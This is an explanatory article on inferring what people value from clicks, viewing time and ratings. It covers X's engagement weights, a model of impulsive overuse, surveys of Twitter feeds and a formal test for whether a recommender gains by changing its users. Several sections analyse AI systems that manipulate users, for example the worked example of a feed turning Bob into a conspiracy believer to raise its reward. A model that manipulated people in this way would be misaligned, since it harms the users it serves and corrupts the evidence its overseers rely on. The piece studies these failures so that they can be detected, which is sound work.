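# Learning What People Value from Their Behaviour Without Manipulating Them

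## What it means to learn values from behaviour

Learning values from behaviour means working out what a person cares about from what they do, and using that to decide what to show or do next. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos, songs or products a person sees, do this every time someone opens a feed. AI assistants depend on it too, because their developers train them towards answers that people have approved. In both cases, the evidence is mostly actions such as clicks, viewing time, purchases and thumbs-up ratings.

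A value here is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to guide their choices, rather than a passing want or a means to some other end. Someone may value friendship and still spend the evening scrolling, and the learner observes only the scrolling. Platforms call the behaviour they count "engagement". *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as the behaviours that users produce in normal use and that someone thinks correlate with value to the user, the platform or another party. The link between the click and the value is therefore a hypothesis, which the operator adopts when it decides what to count.

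### Once round the loop

Most large recommenders share a design, which Stray and colleagues describe in simplified form. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules, leaving a pool of sometimes billions. A fast, crude search narrows the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment. A slower model predicts how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways, and a formula combines those predictions into a single score. The system sorts the candidates by score, often reorders them for variety, and displays the list. It then adds what the user read and ignored to the history it uses for its next predictions, and engineers retrain the models on the same data.

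The social network X, then still Twitter, put real numbers on this in 2023 when it released much of its code. No major platform had published its engagement formula before, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt that version. It gathered about 1,500 candidate posts per request, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and a neural network estimated the probability of each kind of reaction. The score was a weighted sum:

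score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + further terms

In an example with invented probabilities, the system expects a user to reply to one post with probability 2%, repost it with 5% and like it with 10%, which gives a weighted score of 0.37. For a second post the probabilities are 0.5%, 10% and 40%, which gives 0.3675, so the first post ranks slightly higher. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other two weights are held constant, the first post's score falls to 0.20 and the second's to 0.325, so the second post now ranks higher even though the user has not changed.

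Li and Gao separate the probabilities from the weights. The probabilities are forecasts, which the user's later behaviour can show to be wrong. The weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth, and counting replies more accurately does not settle what a reply is worth. X still uses a weighted combination of predicted reactions, though much else has changed since 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found about 1,700 candidates per request in the 2025 code, and X now makes its predictions with a model based on Grok, its own language model.

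Training an assistant follows the same pattern. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts those judgements. Further training then pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the learned reward function as a representation of a person's preferences. The weighted sum plays the same role in a feed. In both cases the score shapes the system's policy, the rule it uses to pick its next action. But a feed learns largely from the person it serves, while an assistant may learn from the judgements of paid raters who will never meet its users.

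### Revealed preference and Samuelson's warning

In 1938, Paul Samuelson introduced a theory for inferring what people prefer from what they choose over the available alternatives, which became known as revealed preference. Hands explains in *The Road to Rationalization* that the early theory of demand rested on feelings of pleasure, which nobody can observe, and that Samuelson hoped to base it on observable choices instead. The theory requires people to choose consistently. If a shopper takes A when B is also available, the shopper has revealed a preference for A and should take B only when A is unavailable.

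People can have good reasons to violate even this modest demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in a basket, and so seems to prefer nothing to an apple. If the basket also held an orange, she would take the apple. Her taste in fruit is the same in both cases, but taking the last piece is rude. A choice is therefore evidence only together with its alternatives, and a log that records a click but not the other options on the screen is missing part of that evidence.

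The other obvious source is stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Asking can reveal preferences that watching cannot, such as those between outcomes that nobody gets to choose. Some philosophers treat the answer as one more piece of behaviour, while others treat it as a report from the only person with direct access to the preference. Stray and colleagues list the practical problems: the wording of questions changes the results, people give answers that make them look good, and platforms can survey only a very small fraction of their users. Behavioural records are many orders of magnitude larger than survey data.

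Samuelson did not think his theory showed what was good for people. He wrote in the 1938 paper that nothing in it "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", except by exposing confusion in the older theory. A year earlier, he had denied any link between welfare and the utility in his model of how people discount the future. People's choices don't always show what is good for them, because people also choose out of concern for others, loyalty to a tradition or a sense of justice. A person who gives up a weekend for a sick neighbour has not shown that doing so was good for them. The encyclopedia concludes that preference cannot be strongly tied to both choice and welfare.

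Predicting clicks requires no view about welfare. The warning applies when a company ranks by the prediction and then describes the ranking as what users want for their lives. The company is then drawing a conclusion about welfare from behaviour, which Samuelson declined to do.

### Why revealed preference survives its critics

Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Elizabeth Anderson all objected to Samuelson's method of inferring preferences from choices, but it is still widely used. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) gives the best account of why, though it also criticises the method. Choices reflect a person's local situation in detail, down to the particular item. They show which priorities a person kept when they had to give something up, whereas people can state priorities without giving up anything. People make choices in nearly every domain of life, and those choices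 mix morality, prudence and whim in the proportions the person actually used. Choices are also easy to collect and check, because even someone who is neither introspective nor eloquent can buy one thing and leave another, and the purchase leaves a record.

The underlying worry is paternalism. If people know best about their own lives, an engineer needs a very good justification for overriding their choices in the name of their "real" values. Edelman agrees that people know best, but denies that their choices are conclusive evidence of what they know. He proposes asking what people were looking for when they chose, and concedes that this takes more introspection and is much harder to verify.

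Behaviour has a good reputation as evidence of what people value because it shows real trade-offs, but this applies to some signals more than others. A purchase costs money and a vote requires at least a trip to the polling station, while a click takes a fraction of a second and so involves little trade-off.

### Three ways the learning goes wrong

**Circumstances or other people can restrict the choice.** Edelman gives the example of someone who buys a car because they need it to get to work. The buyer makes a real sacrifice for the car, but a learner would be wrong to infer a taste for cars, because the buyer might have preferred a decent bus that nobody offered. More data makes this error worse. If everyone in town needs a car, ten thousand purchases support the wrong conclusion more strongly than ten. Sometimes the buyer knows that the situation forced the choice, and sometimes a seller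 has narrowed the options without the buyer noticing. In both cases, a system that counts the sale as satisfaction rewards whoever narrowed the options.

**The system changes the person it learns from.** Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series. After six episodes, a viewer may watch the seventh so as not to have wasted the first six. The log shows seven completed episodes, just as it would for a devoted fan. A change in preferences is not necessarily a problem. People's preferences shift with age, habit, imitation of friends and new information, and some of the best things a recommender can do, such as introducing someone to jazz, also change preferences. The problem is that the system treats the changed behaviour as evidence of what the person wanted all along. The system has an influence incentive when every policy that scores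 best on its objective produces such a change in the person.

**Participants game the learner.** Gaming means acting or reporting differently to steer what a system learns. Clickbait is a familiar example. Early recommenders ranked items by the chance of a click, so a publisher could get a thin story ranked highly by giving it a lurid headline. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe how operators responded by adding measures that are harder to fake, such as how long a reader stays on the page before coming back. They also warn that moving from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Users can game the system too, for instance by clicking "like" on things they don't enjoy in the hope of getting a better feed.

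These failures need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. Platforms keep their ranking systems secret partly to make gaming harder, but secrecy doesn't help the worker without a bus, and it stops outsiders from finding out whether the system is changing its users. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system that models how people will respond to it in order to resist gaming may end up manipulating them.

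### What counts as manipulation

Researchers who study gaming, where people exploit a system, sometimes call it "strategic manipulation", which is easily confused with a system's manipulation of people. Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by a system using four features, all hard to observe, and leave open which of them a final definition must include. Requiring all four gives a strict working definition, under which a system manipulates a person when its training rewards influencing them (incentive), it acts as if planning that influence (intent), the person is unaware of how it is happening (covertness), and the person ends up worse off (harm).

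A system has an incentive to manipulate people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Finding such an incentive requires examining the whole training set-up as well as the objective, including how much power the system has over people and how far ahead it optimises. Outsiders can seldom do this. X has been unusually open, publishing around 615,000 lines of code, yet Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on models, services, label lists or settings missing from the release. The parts that decide filtering and ranking were among the least open to inspection. A system with an incentive to manipulate may still never do so if it has too little data or training. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits without such an incentive, by imitating text that contains them.

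Intent separates a pattern from an accident. A recommender that tries out random videos may hit on a harmful one without any plan. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they add that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. The proposed tests require knowing what the system foresees and what it is trying to maximise, but neither is written down anywhere in a language model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots under European law, suggests imputing intent from the designers, the product's purpose, the user's own aims or the foreseeable effects. This may well be enough to assign responsibility, but it won't show an engineer whether the model plans.

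The natural test for covertness, asking people whether they noticed anything, is unreliable because they may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself nudges them towards saying yes. Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does, because a person who sees the influence and does not assent to it is being coerced rather than manipulated. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the guilt trip as a counterexample, since it works on people who can see it. This is a good objection, because coercion, on the account Carroll and colleagues cite, leaves the target only one acceptable option, and the target of a guilt trip can usually still refuse. It is therefore safer to treat covertness as a warning sign of manipulation than as a requirement for it.

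A system's action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and it is unclear which alternative to compare against. The person might have seen a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or none at all. Comparing them with their earlier self does not solve the problem, because people also change in harmless ways, such as by learning something from the news. The companies with the best access to the evidence also have the least reason to publish findings that their own systems cause harm.

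### An order of work

Someone building or judging a value-learning process does best to start with what the behavioural signal means, because misreading a click introduces errors into everything computed from it. The next step is to test whether the objective rewards the system for changing its users, preferably before anyone uses it. Judging such changes requires a baseline set of preferences that the system did not shape, and the choice of baseline needs its own justification. It is clear only after these steps what further evidence to collect, whether from interviews about past choices, surveys, return visits or user controls. Users, creators and raters may game any new source of evidence, so the next step is to add defences. Chatbots trained on approval need separate treatment, since they may influence the people whose approval they are trained on. The last step is to measure the running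 system, and this has to continue because users, creators and the models themselves keep changing after launch.

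## Checking what clicks, viewing time and purchases reveal

Someone scrolling through a feed skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives six possible explanations, and the log would record the same twelve seconds for each. The viewer may like videos of that kind and want more of them. The video may only have been eye-catching, in which case the viewer may have no preference between the two, may want more like the one they skipped, or may think both were a waste of time and want something else. A partner may have started talking to them, or they may have hate-watched the video.

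Collecting more data rules out some of these explanations. Partners interrupt more or less at random, so over thousands of views they won't favour one kind of video by much. But a viewer who stops at every lurid thumbnail, and regrets it every time, produces a large, consistent and misleading record. Checking a signal mostly means looking for repeated errors like this.

Brown argues that behavioural signals are a poor guide to meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. (He follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in calling them second-order desires.) Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

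### A model of the user who stays too long

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned this worry into a model simple enough to work through by hand. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, when the guest may have been hoping someone would move it. Like the host, the platform in their model means well. It ignores advertising revenue and tries only to make users happy, but it can still make them worse off because it infers how happy they are from how long they stay.

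The model divides the user into an impulsive system 1, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective system 2, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Items arrive one at a time. With probability p, which they call "moreishness", an item appeals to system 1, and the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q, which they call "span". Once it has had enough, further items give it nothing. Each item that system 2 wants is worth v to it on average. For every item, wanted or not, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

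To get the expected length of a session, count the wanted items first. System 2 wants the first item, then a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). After that, system 1 may keep the user there. The user sees one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Therefore:

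expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Only the wanted items yield v, but all of them cost W:

net utility = v/(1 − q) − W × (expected session length)

Kleinberg and colleagues group the terms differently, as (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), which is equivalent. They also set the minimum at zero, because System 2 decides whether to open the app, and a user who expects to lose by opening it stays away.

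Take q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, and let the platform's content become steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Expected items per session | Net utility of a session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 19 if the user came | −4, so the user quits |

A team running successive experiments along this path would see sessions grow from 10 items to 15 and count every step as a success, until the user left the platform. In this example, sessions are longest exactly when the user gets nothing out of the visit, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever only moreishness changes. This may be why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

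Net utility can also rise when sessions get longer. Suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.9 to about 0.93. The average session again goes from 10 items to 14, but net utility rises from 5 to 7. The platform can't use average session length to tell this change from the one in the table, which cut net utility to 1.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since people may also be glad to have seen the content that grabs them. If v rises by as much as p and the other numbers stay the same, utility climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, when p is near 0.68 and sessions run to about 12 items. It then falls, reaching zero at about 24 items. A platform that stopped raising p at the peak would leave its users better off, but its session data would give it no reason to stop there.

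Engagement can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p at 0, stretching the content so that q rises to 0.95 and v falls to 1.2 doubles the session to 20 items but reduces utility from 5 to 4. They prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most useful content, the engaging content is either more moreish, or longer-lasting and worth less per item. Maximising engagement is therefore fairly safe where nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. These conditions may hold for a library of recipes but are unlikely to hold for a general video feed.

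The model assumes that items don't vary systematically over a session, that users forecast their own utility accurately, and that nobody forms a habit. Given these simplifications, it is best used as a list of things to measure.

### Measuring moreishness

The most direct measure is to ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the worked case with p = 0.8, users want 10 items and consume 14. The gap of 4 equals p/(1 − p), so an analyst could recover p from the two averages alone. But platforms should not use the gap as a target, because they can bring it to zero by driving everyone away, and where moreish content is also better content, the version of the platform with the smallest gap isn't the one that serves people best.

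Satisfaction surveys need more careful analysis than they usually get. Checking whether people report being happier after longer sessions, for example, can be misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a formula for the average utility of sessions of a given length. With p at 0.8, it gives about −0.3 for a session of seven items and about 4.4 for a session of thirty, because very long sessions mostly happen when system 2 has stayed interested. An analyst would see that heavy users were satisfied and conclude that longer sessions are better, even though raising p to 0.8 had removed four fifths of the average user's benefit. Showing one group the new ranking and another the old one avoids this mistake, because it tests whether the change that lengthened sessions also lowered survey scores. Surveys are too sparse to rank every item, but there are enough of them for this comparison.

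Session length also needs to be read alongside the number of visitors. As content becomes more moreish, the users with better things to do (a high W) are the first to stop visiting. Those who remain have long sessions, so the average session length among visitors rises while the audience shrinks. Total engagement across the whole user base, including those who stayed away, shows this loss.

Design changes can serve as experiments too. A prompt to take a break barely affects someone who is still interested, but it gives someone who was staying only because of system 1 a chance to leave. If many people leave straight after the prompt, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay does the opposite by removing a moment when system 2 could have taken over. If switching it on increases viewing time much more for celebrity gossip than for science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg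 and colleagues concede that these inferences depend on the designer's intuition about how a prompt or autoplay affects people, which can't be learned from the data alone.

### Evidence that people regret their use

The best evidence that moreishness is more than a modelling device comes from people who restrict themselves. Brown reports an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let participants set limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Although there was no reward for doing so, 78% of participants set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Setting a limit is a choice, so this evidence does not rely on what people say about their habits.

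A 16% cut doesn't show that people regret everything they would otherwise have watched. The other 84% remains, and someone who sets a limit because of one app may also lose some harmless browsing.

Regret can also have nothing to do with impulse. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn and colleagues asked students what it would take to get them off TikTok and Instagram. Many wanted to be paid to quit on their own, but would themselves have paid for everyone, including them, to quit together. Even a reflective user with perfect self-control would stay as long as the others did, since quitting alone means missing what friends are talking about.

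This undermines the test of counting active users. In the model, a popular platform lowers W for everyone, because an evening away from it is worth less when all one's friends are on it. The number of users may then stay high even if most of them would abolish the platform. Asking whether they would rather it didn't exist would reveal this preference, which a question about keeping their account would not detect.

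### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter ranked highly with what its users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then read the tweets from both feeds in random order and said what emotions each one expressed and provoked, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also rated the slant of political tweets and their hostility to the other side.

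Comparison with the chronological feed helps separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of whom people choose to follow, which was difficult in earlier studies. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

Milli and colleagues give the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers varied within the chronological feed. Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger (by 0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and were more hostile to political opponents (0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about the opposing side after reading tweets in the engagement feed (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). They also felt a little happier, as the researchers had predicted, and angrier, sadder and more anxious, which the researchers had not predicted.

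When users rated how much they wanted the tweets, they scored the engagement feed's slightly higher than the chronological feed's overall, by 0.06, but scored its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. So on politics, the ranking kept people reading tweets they would rather not have seen, while on everything else it did about as well as showing the latest posts. These effects are modest and don't show that engagement is worthless as a signal. They suggest that its errors are concentrated in political content, a pattern that an average over the whole feed would hide.

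The researchers then simulated a third feed. They scored the twenty or so tweets each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

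When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, much of the hostile content disappeared and the feed did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. This result is encouraging, but the method adds a judgement that the users had not expressed.

Nobody used this third feed. It re-sorted twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform could search a much larger pool and might find civil posts from opponents that readers would welcome. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. An answer given just after reading a tweet shows how the person felt then, and that feeling may not last. Only field tests that run for weeks can establish whether a ranking changes anyone's views.

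### Likes, reposts and replies are different evidence

"Engagement" covers several behaviours, which may give opposite indications of what a person values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined these behaviours separately in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In autumn 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X and asked them about a standard list of 19 values, including tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers calculated how closely each person's ranking of the values matched the ranking implied by their feed, on a scale where 1 is the same order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order.

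Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values reasonably well (0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was very slightly positive.

Likes and reposts reflected people's values better than replies did. Likes matched people's values at 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans, and reposts matched at 0.41 and 0.28. Replies scored −0.07 and 0.06, so they carried almost no information about values. People often reply to argue. Yet in the formula that Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. In Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, explains that people engage with some posts because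 they agree and with others because they are angry, but platforms treat both as a desire for more.

The evidence on replies is limited. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people in a single day, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement. Epstein and colleagues say the proposed loop, in which people argue with a post and the algorithm shows them more to argue with, still needs a causal test. Any platform could run one by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users. The study also supports checking each behaviour separately against what users say they value before giving it a weight, which is easier than running an experiment.

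### When the display influences the answer

People stop to make a judgement when they rate something, which makes ratings look like better evidence than clicks, but the predicted ratings that recommenders often show first can influence that judgement. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) secretly raised or lowered the predicted ratings they showed people before a television programme. The viewers' own ratings shifted towards the number they had seen.

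Anchoring, the pull that an arbitrary number exerts on a later estimate, does particular damage when the ratings it distorts go back into the system. If the software predicts four stars and displays them, some viewers who would have given three will give four, and the prediction will look more accurate than it was. The same problem arises when a shop displays a score beside a product and then treats a purchase as independent proof that the score was right. A simple safeguard is to hide the prediction from a random sample of users and compare their ratings with everyone else's. The difference measures the pull, and the system should learn from the sample's ratings rather than the others.

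### Deciding which choices to count

Discarding ratings that people gave with a number in view is one case of a more general proposal. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) wanted a way for economists to judge welfare from choices even when the choices conflict. They describe each choice by the options on offer and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone deciding on the chooser's behalf. Their examples include the time of the decision, how the options are presented, which option is the default, and exposure to an anchor.

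They then replace revealed preference with a more cautious relation, in which a person unambiguously chooses one thing over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Suppose a woman picks a documentary over prank videos at noon and the pranks over the documentary at midnight. Neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. The analyst can then prune the data by discarding some choices before applying the rule, such as those made in situations that confused or manipulated the chooser. If the analyst discards the midnight choice, the documentary is unambiguously chosen over the pranks.

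But someone has to decide that choices made at midnight don't count. Bernheim and Rangel describe two sides of this dispute. One holds that people choose best in advance, before temptation distorts their judgement. The other replies that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and overthink it from a distance. Choices alone cannot show which side is right, so Bernheim and Rangel would keep both kinds of choice as evidence and accept the ambiguity unless there is a good reason to drop one.

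Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people have "real" preferences that economists can recover by stripping away error. They argue that economists who try this are imagining a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a flawed psychological shell. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and had to name a selling price valued it at $7.12. The wording of the offer shouldn't more than double the value of a mug, but it is hard to say which price is the mistake. In another experiment, workers ordering a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they ordered in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of the order is a poor reason for wanting a different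 snack a week later, but that doesn't show which choice is the mistake.

Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, argues against treating a person's true preference as whatever they would choose with balanced attention, because nobody can define balance. If it means equal attention to every attribute of a snack, someone must first decide whether health and slimness are one attribute or two, and that decision will change the result.

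Others have defended the search for purified preferences. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, disputes that they lack a psychological basis or supporting evidence. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that the idea doesn't need an inner agent if rationality means coherence among a person's attitudes instead of a hidden process of correct reasoning. This helps with the philosophy of mind but less with the mug example, since a student could become coherent by settling on either price.

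The objection weakens some methods more than others. Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule survives it because the rule refers only to choices and allows for conflicts between them. The two-system model is more exposed because it assumes that system 2 reflects what the user values, and someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos might disagree. Some choices are plain mistakes, though. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes one when it pays more for exactly the same gas and electricity. Accidental taps and videos that played to an empty room are also mistakes, and an engineer can justifiably delete them. Late-night viewing doesn't belong in that category, and the better evidence about it is what users do about it themselves. If someone sets a limit for the hours after eleven, the analyst has a reason to discount those hours that comes from the user.

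Most work on recommenders does not address this dispute. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) observe that the field usually justifies its systems as estimating and then satisfying people's preferences, which is a claim about welfare. They argue that researchers have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and rely instead on economic theories that decades of behavioural research have contradicted. Their criticism repeats Samuelson's warning, this time to engineers. One response is to recommend less. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which concerns systems that suggest places to go, proposes that the system make no suggestion, or a safer one, when it is doubtful that an outing will be worth the journey.

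Still, what people say about themselves isn't the final authority. Brown, though critical of clicks, gives the example of the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept recommending to her. Her viewing had revealed something she couldn't have reported if asked. But Brown adds that users can be badly wrong about why a recommendation appeared, as when the real reason is the neighbourhood they live in. The pattern became evidence through House's own reflection, so a company that had drawn the same conclusion without her would have been guessing.

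### Warning signs

Any of these is a reason to stop treating a signal as evidence of value until someone has looked into it:

- Sessions are getting longer while fewer people open the app.
- A change raises engagement in an experiment and lowers the same users' survey scores.
- People stay much longer than they say they meant to, or set limits on their own use.
- Many users leave as soon as a break prompt gives them the chance.
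- The ranking formula gives a large weight to something people do when they are angry.
- Users see the predicted rating before they give their own.
- The same people choose differently at different times of day, and the team cannot explain why it counts one choice and ignores the other.

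## Testing whether the system gains by changing its users

A team can interpret every signal correctly and still train a system that scores better by changing its users. Engineers can check for this incentive before launch by working out what the best-scoring policy would do to a user who can change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for this purpose. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step decisions. The system takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. One fixed reward function scores every step, so the model has no room for a person who changes their mind. The replacement, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

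- S, the states of the outside world, such as which videos are available;
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, where a cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- A, the actions open to the system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′;
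- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ, which gives the score a person in that cognitive state would give the step.

Each reward function can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober man may have firm views on what his friends should do when he is drunk, and the model represents those views separately from the ones he has while drunk.

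### What counts as influence

Calling a change "influence" requires something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, written π_noop, which does nothing at every step. People change anyway, so even under inaction the person passes through some sequence of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Call that sequence ξ. A policy π influences the person if it makes some sequences more or less likely than they would be under inaction:

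P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive only if this holds for every policy that maximises it. If even one top-scoring policy does not influence the person, the objective passes the test, although training might still produce another that does.

The definition is broad in that it counts side effects. Earlier definitions covered cases where the system gains by changing the person. This one also covers a best-scoring policy that changes people for reasons unrelated to its score, since accidental changes can also do harm. Applying the definition requires knowing what inaction would be, and a feed has no obvious way of doing nothing. In one example, the researchers treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

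### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob starts out disliking conspiracy videos. At each step, the system can show him one, which makes him a believer by the next step, or leave him alone, which returns him to his usual self. In his usual state, Bob scores a conspiracy video at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he scores a video at 100 and being left alone at −100.

The objective has to specify whose scores count. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its total reward over many steps. Their reward is usually a click or something similar, and it comes from whichever Bob is present at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. Over a horizon of H steps, it is:

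U_RT = sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for t = 0 to H − 1

The first video loses 100 and each later one earns 100, so always showing them earns 100H − 200, while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Horizon (steps) | Always do nothing | Always show a conspiracy video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step onwards, the best-scoring policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would have hated at the start.

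A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the scores are correct, converting Bob is right because he ends up with more of what he wants. This assumes that a point from the usual Bob is worth the same as a point from the believer. If the usual Bob knew how the system added up the scores, he could report −1,000 to protect himself. The believer could then raise his own score, and neither would have a reason to stop.

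Maximising real-time reward can also favour actions that the person doesn't want in any cognitive state. Suppose someone scores inaction at 5 and a push at 0, and a push puts them in a state where they score inaction at 25 and another push at 20. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while two pushes followed by inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Pushing earns more because it keeps the person in the state where they give higher scores.

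Still, an influence incentive is not always a fault. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while a fitness app decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. Many people would want the app to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so someone has to judge whether the influence that the test detects is acceptable.

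### Why no horizon is safe in general

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time reward over long horizons. It covers a finite model with two cognitive states and no randomness. The person starts in the first state, the system can take an action that moves them to the second, and they can never go back. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy that never makes the change, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

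The system loses C once when it changes the user, then gains g at every later step, so it benefits overall when H is greater than roughly C/g. For Bob, C is 200 and g is 90, which gives 2.2 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic is the same. The theorem also doesn't give a number for "long enough", so an engineer still has to estimate C and g.

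Shortening the horizon removes some kinds of influence. A system that counts only three steps of reward can't learn a plan that takes five. But a short horizon can also hide the later harm from influence, as happens with clickbait. In an example with invented numbers, a trusting user gives 2 points for real news and 3 for clickbait, but clickbait leaves them disillusioned, and everything they see afterwards earns 1. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait. With a horizon of two steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 + 1 = 4, while starting with news can earn 2 + 3 = 5, so a system that replans at each step keeps choosing news.

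YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also let a recommender learn slower strategies, such as building a habit, that a one-step system could not learn. It is still unknown whether deployed reinforcement-learning recommenders learn such strategies.

An incentive to influence users can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, one point less each step. Influence beats doing nothing only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an auditor who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive.

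### Learners that can steer what they learn

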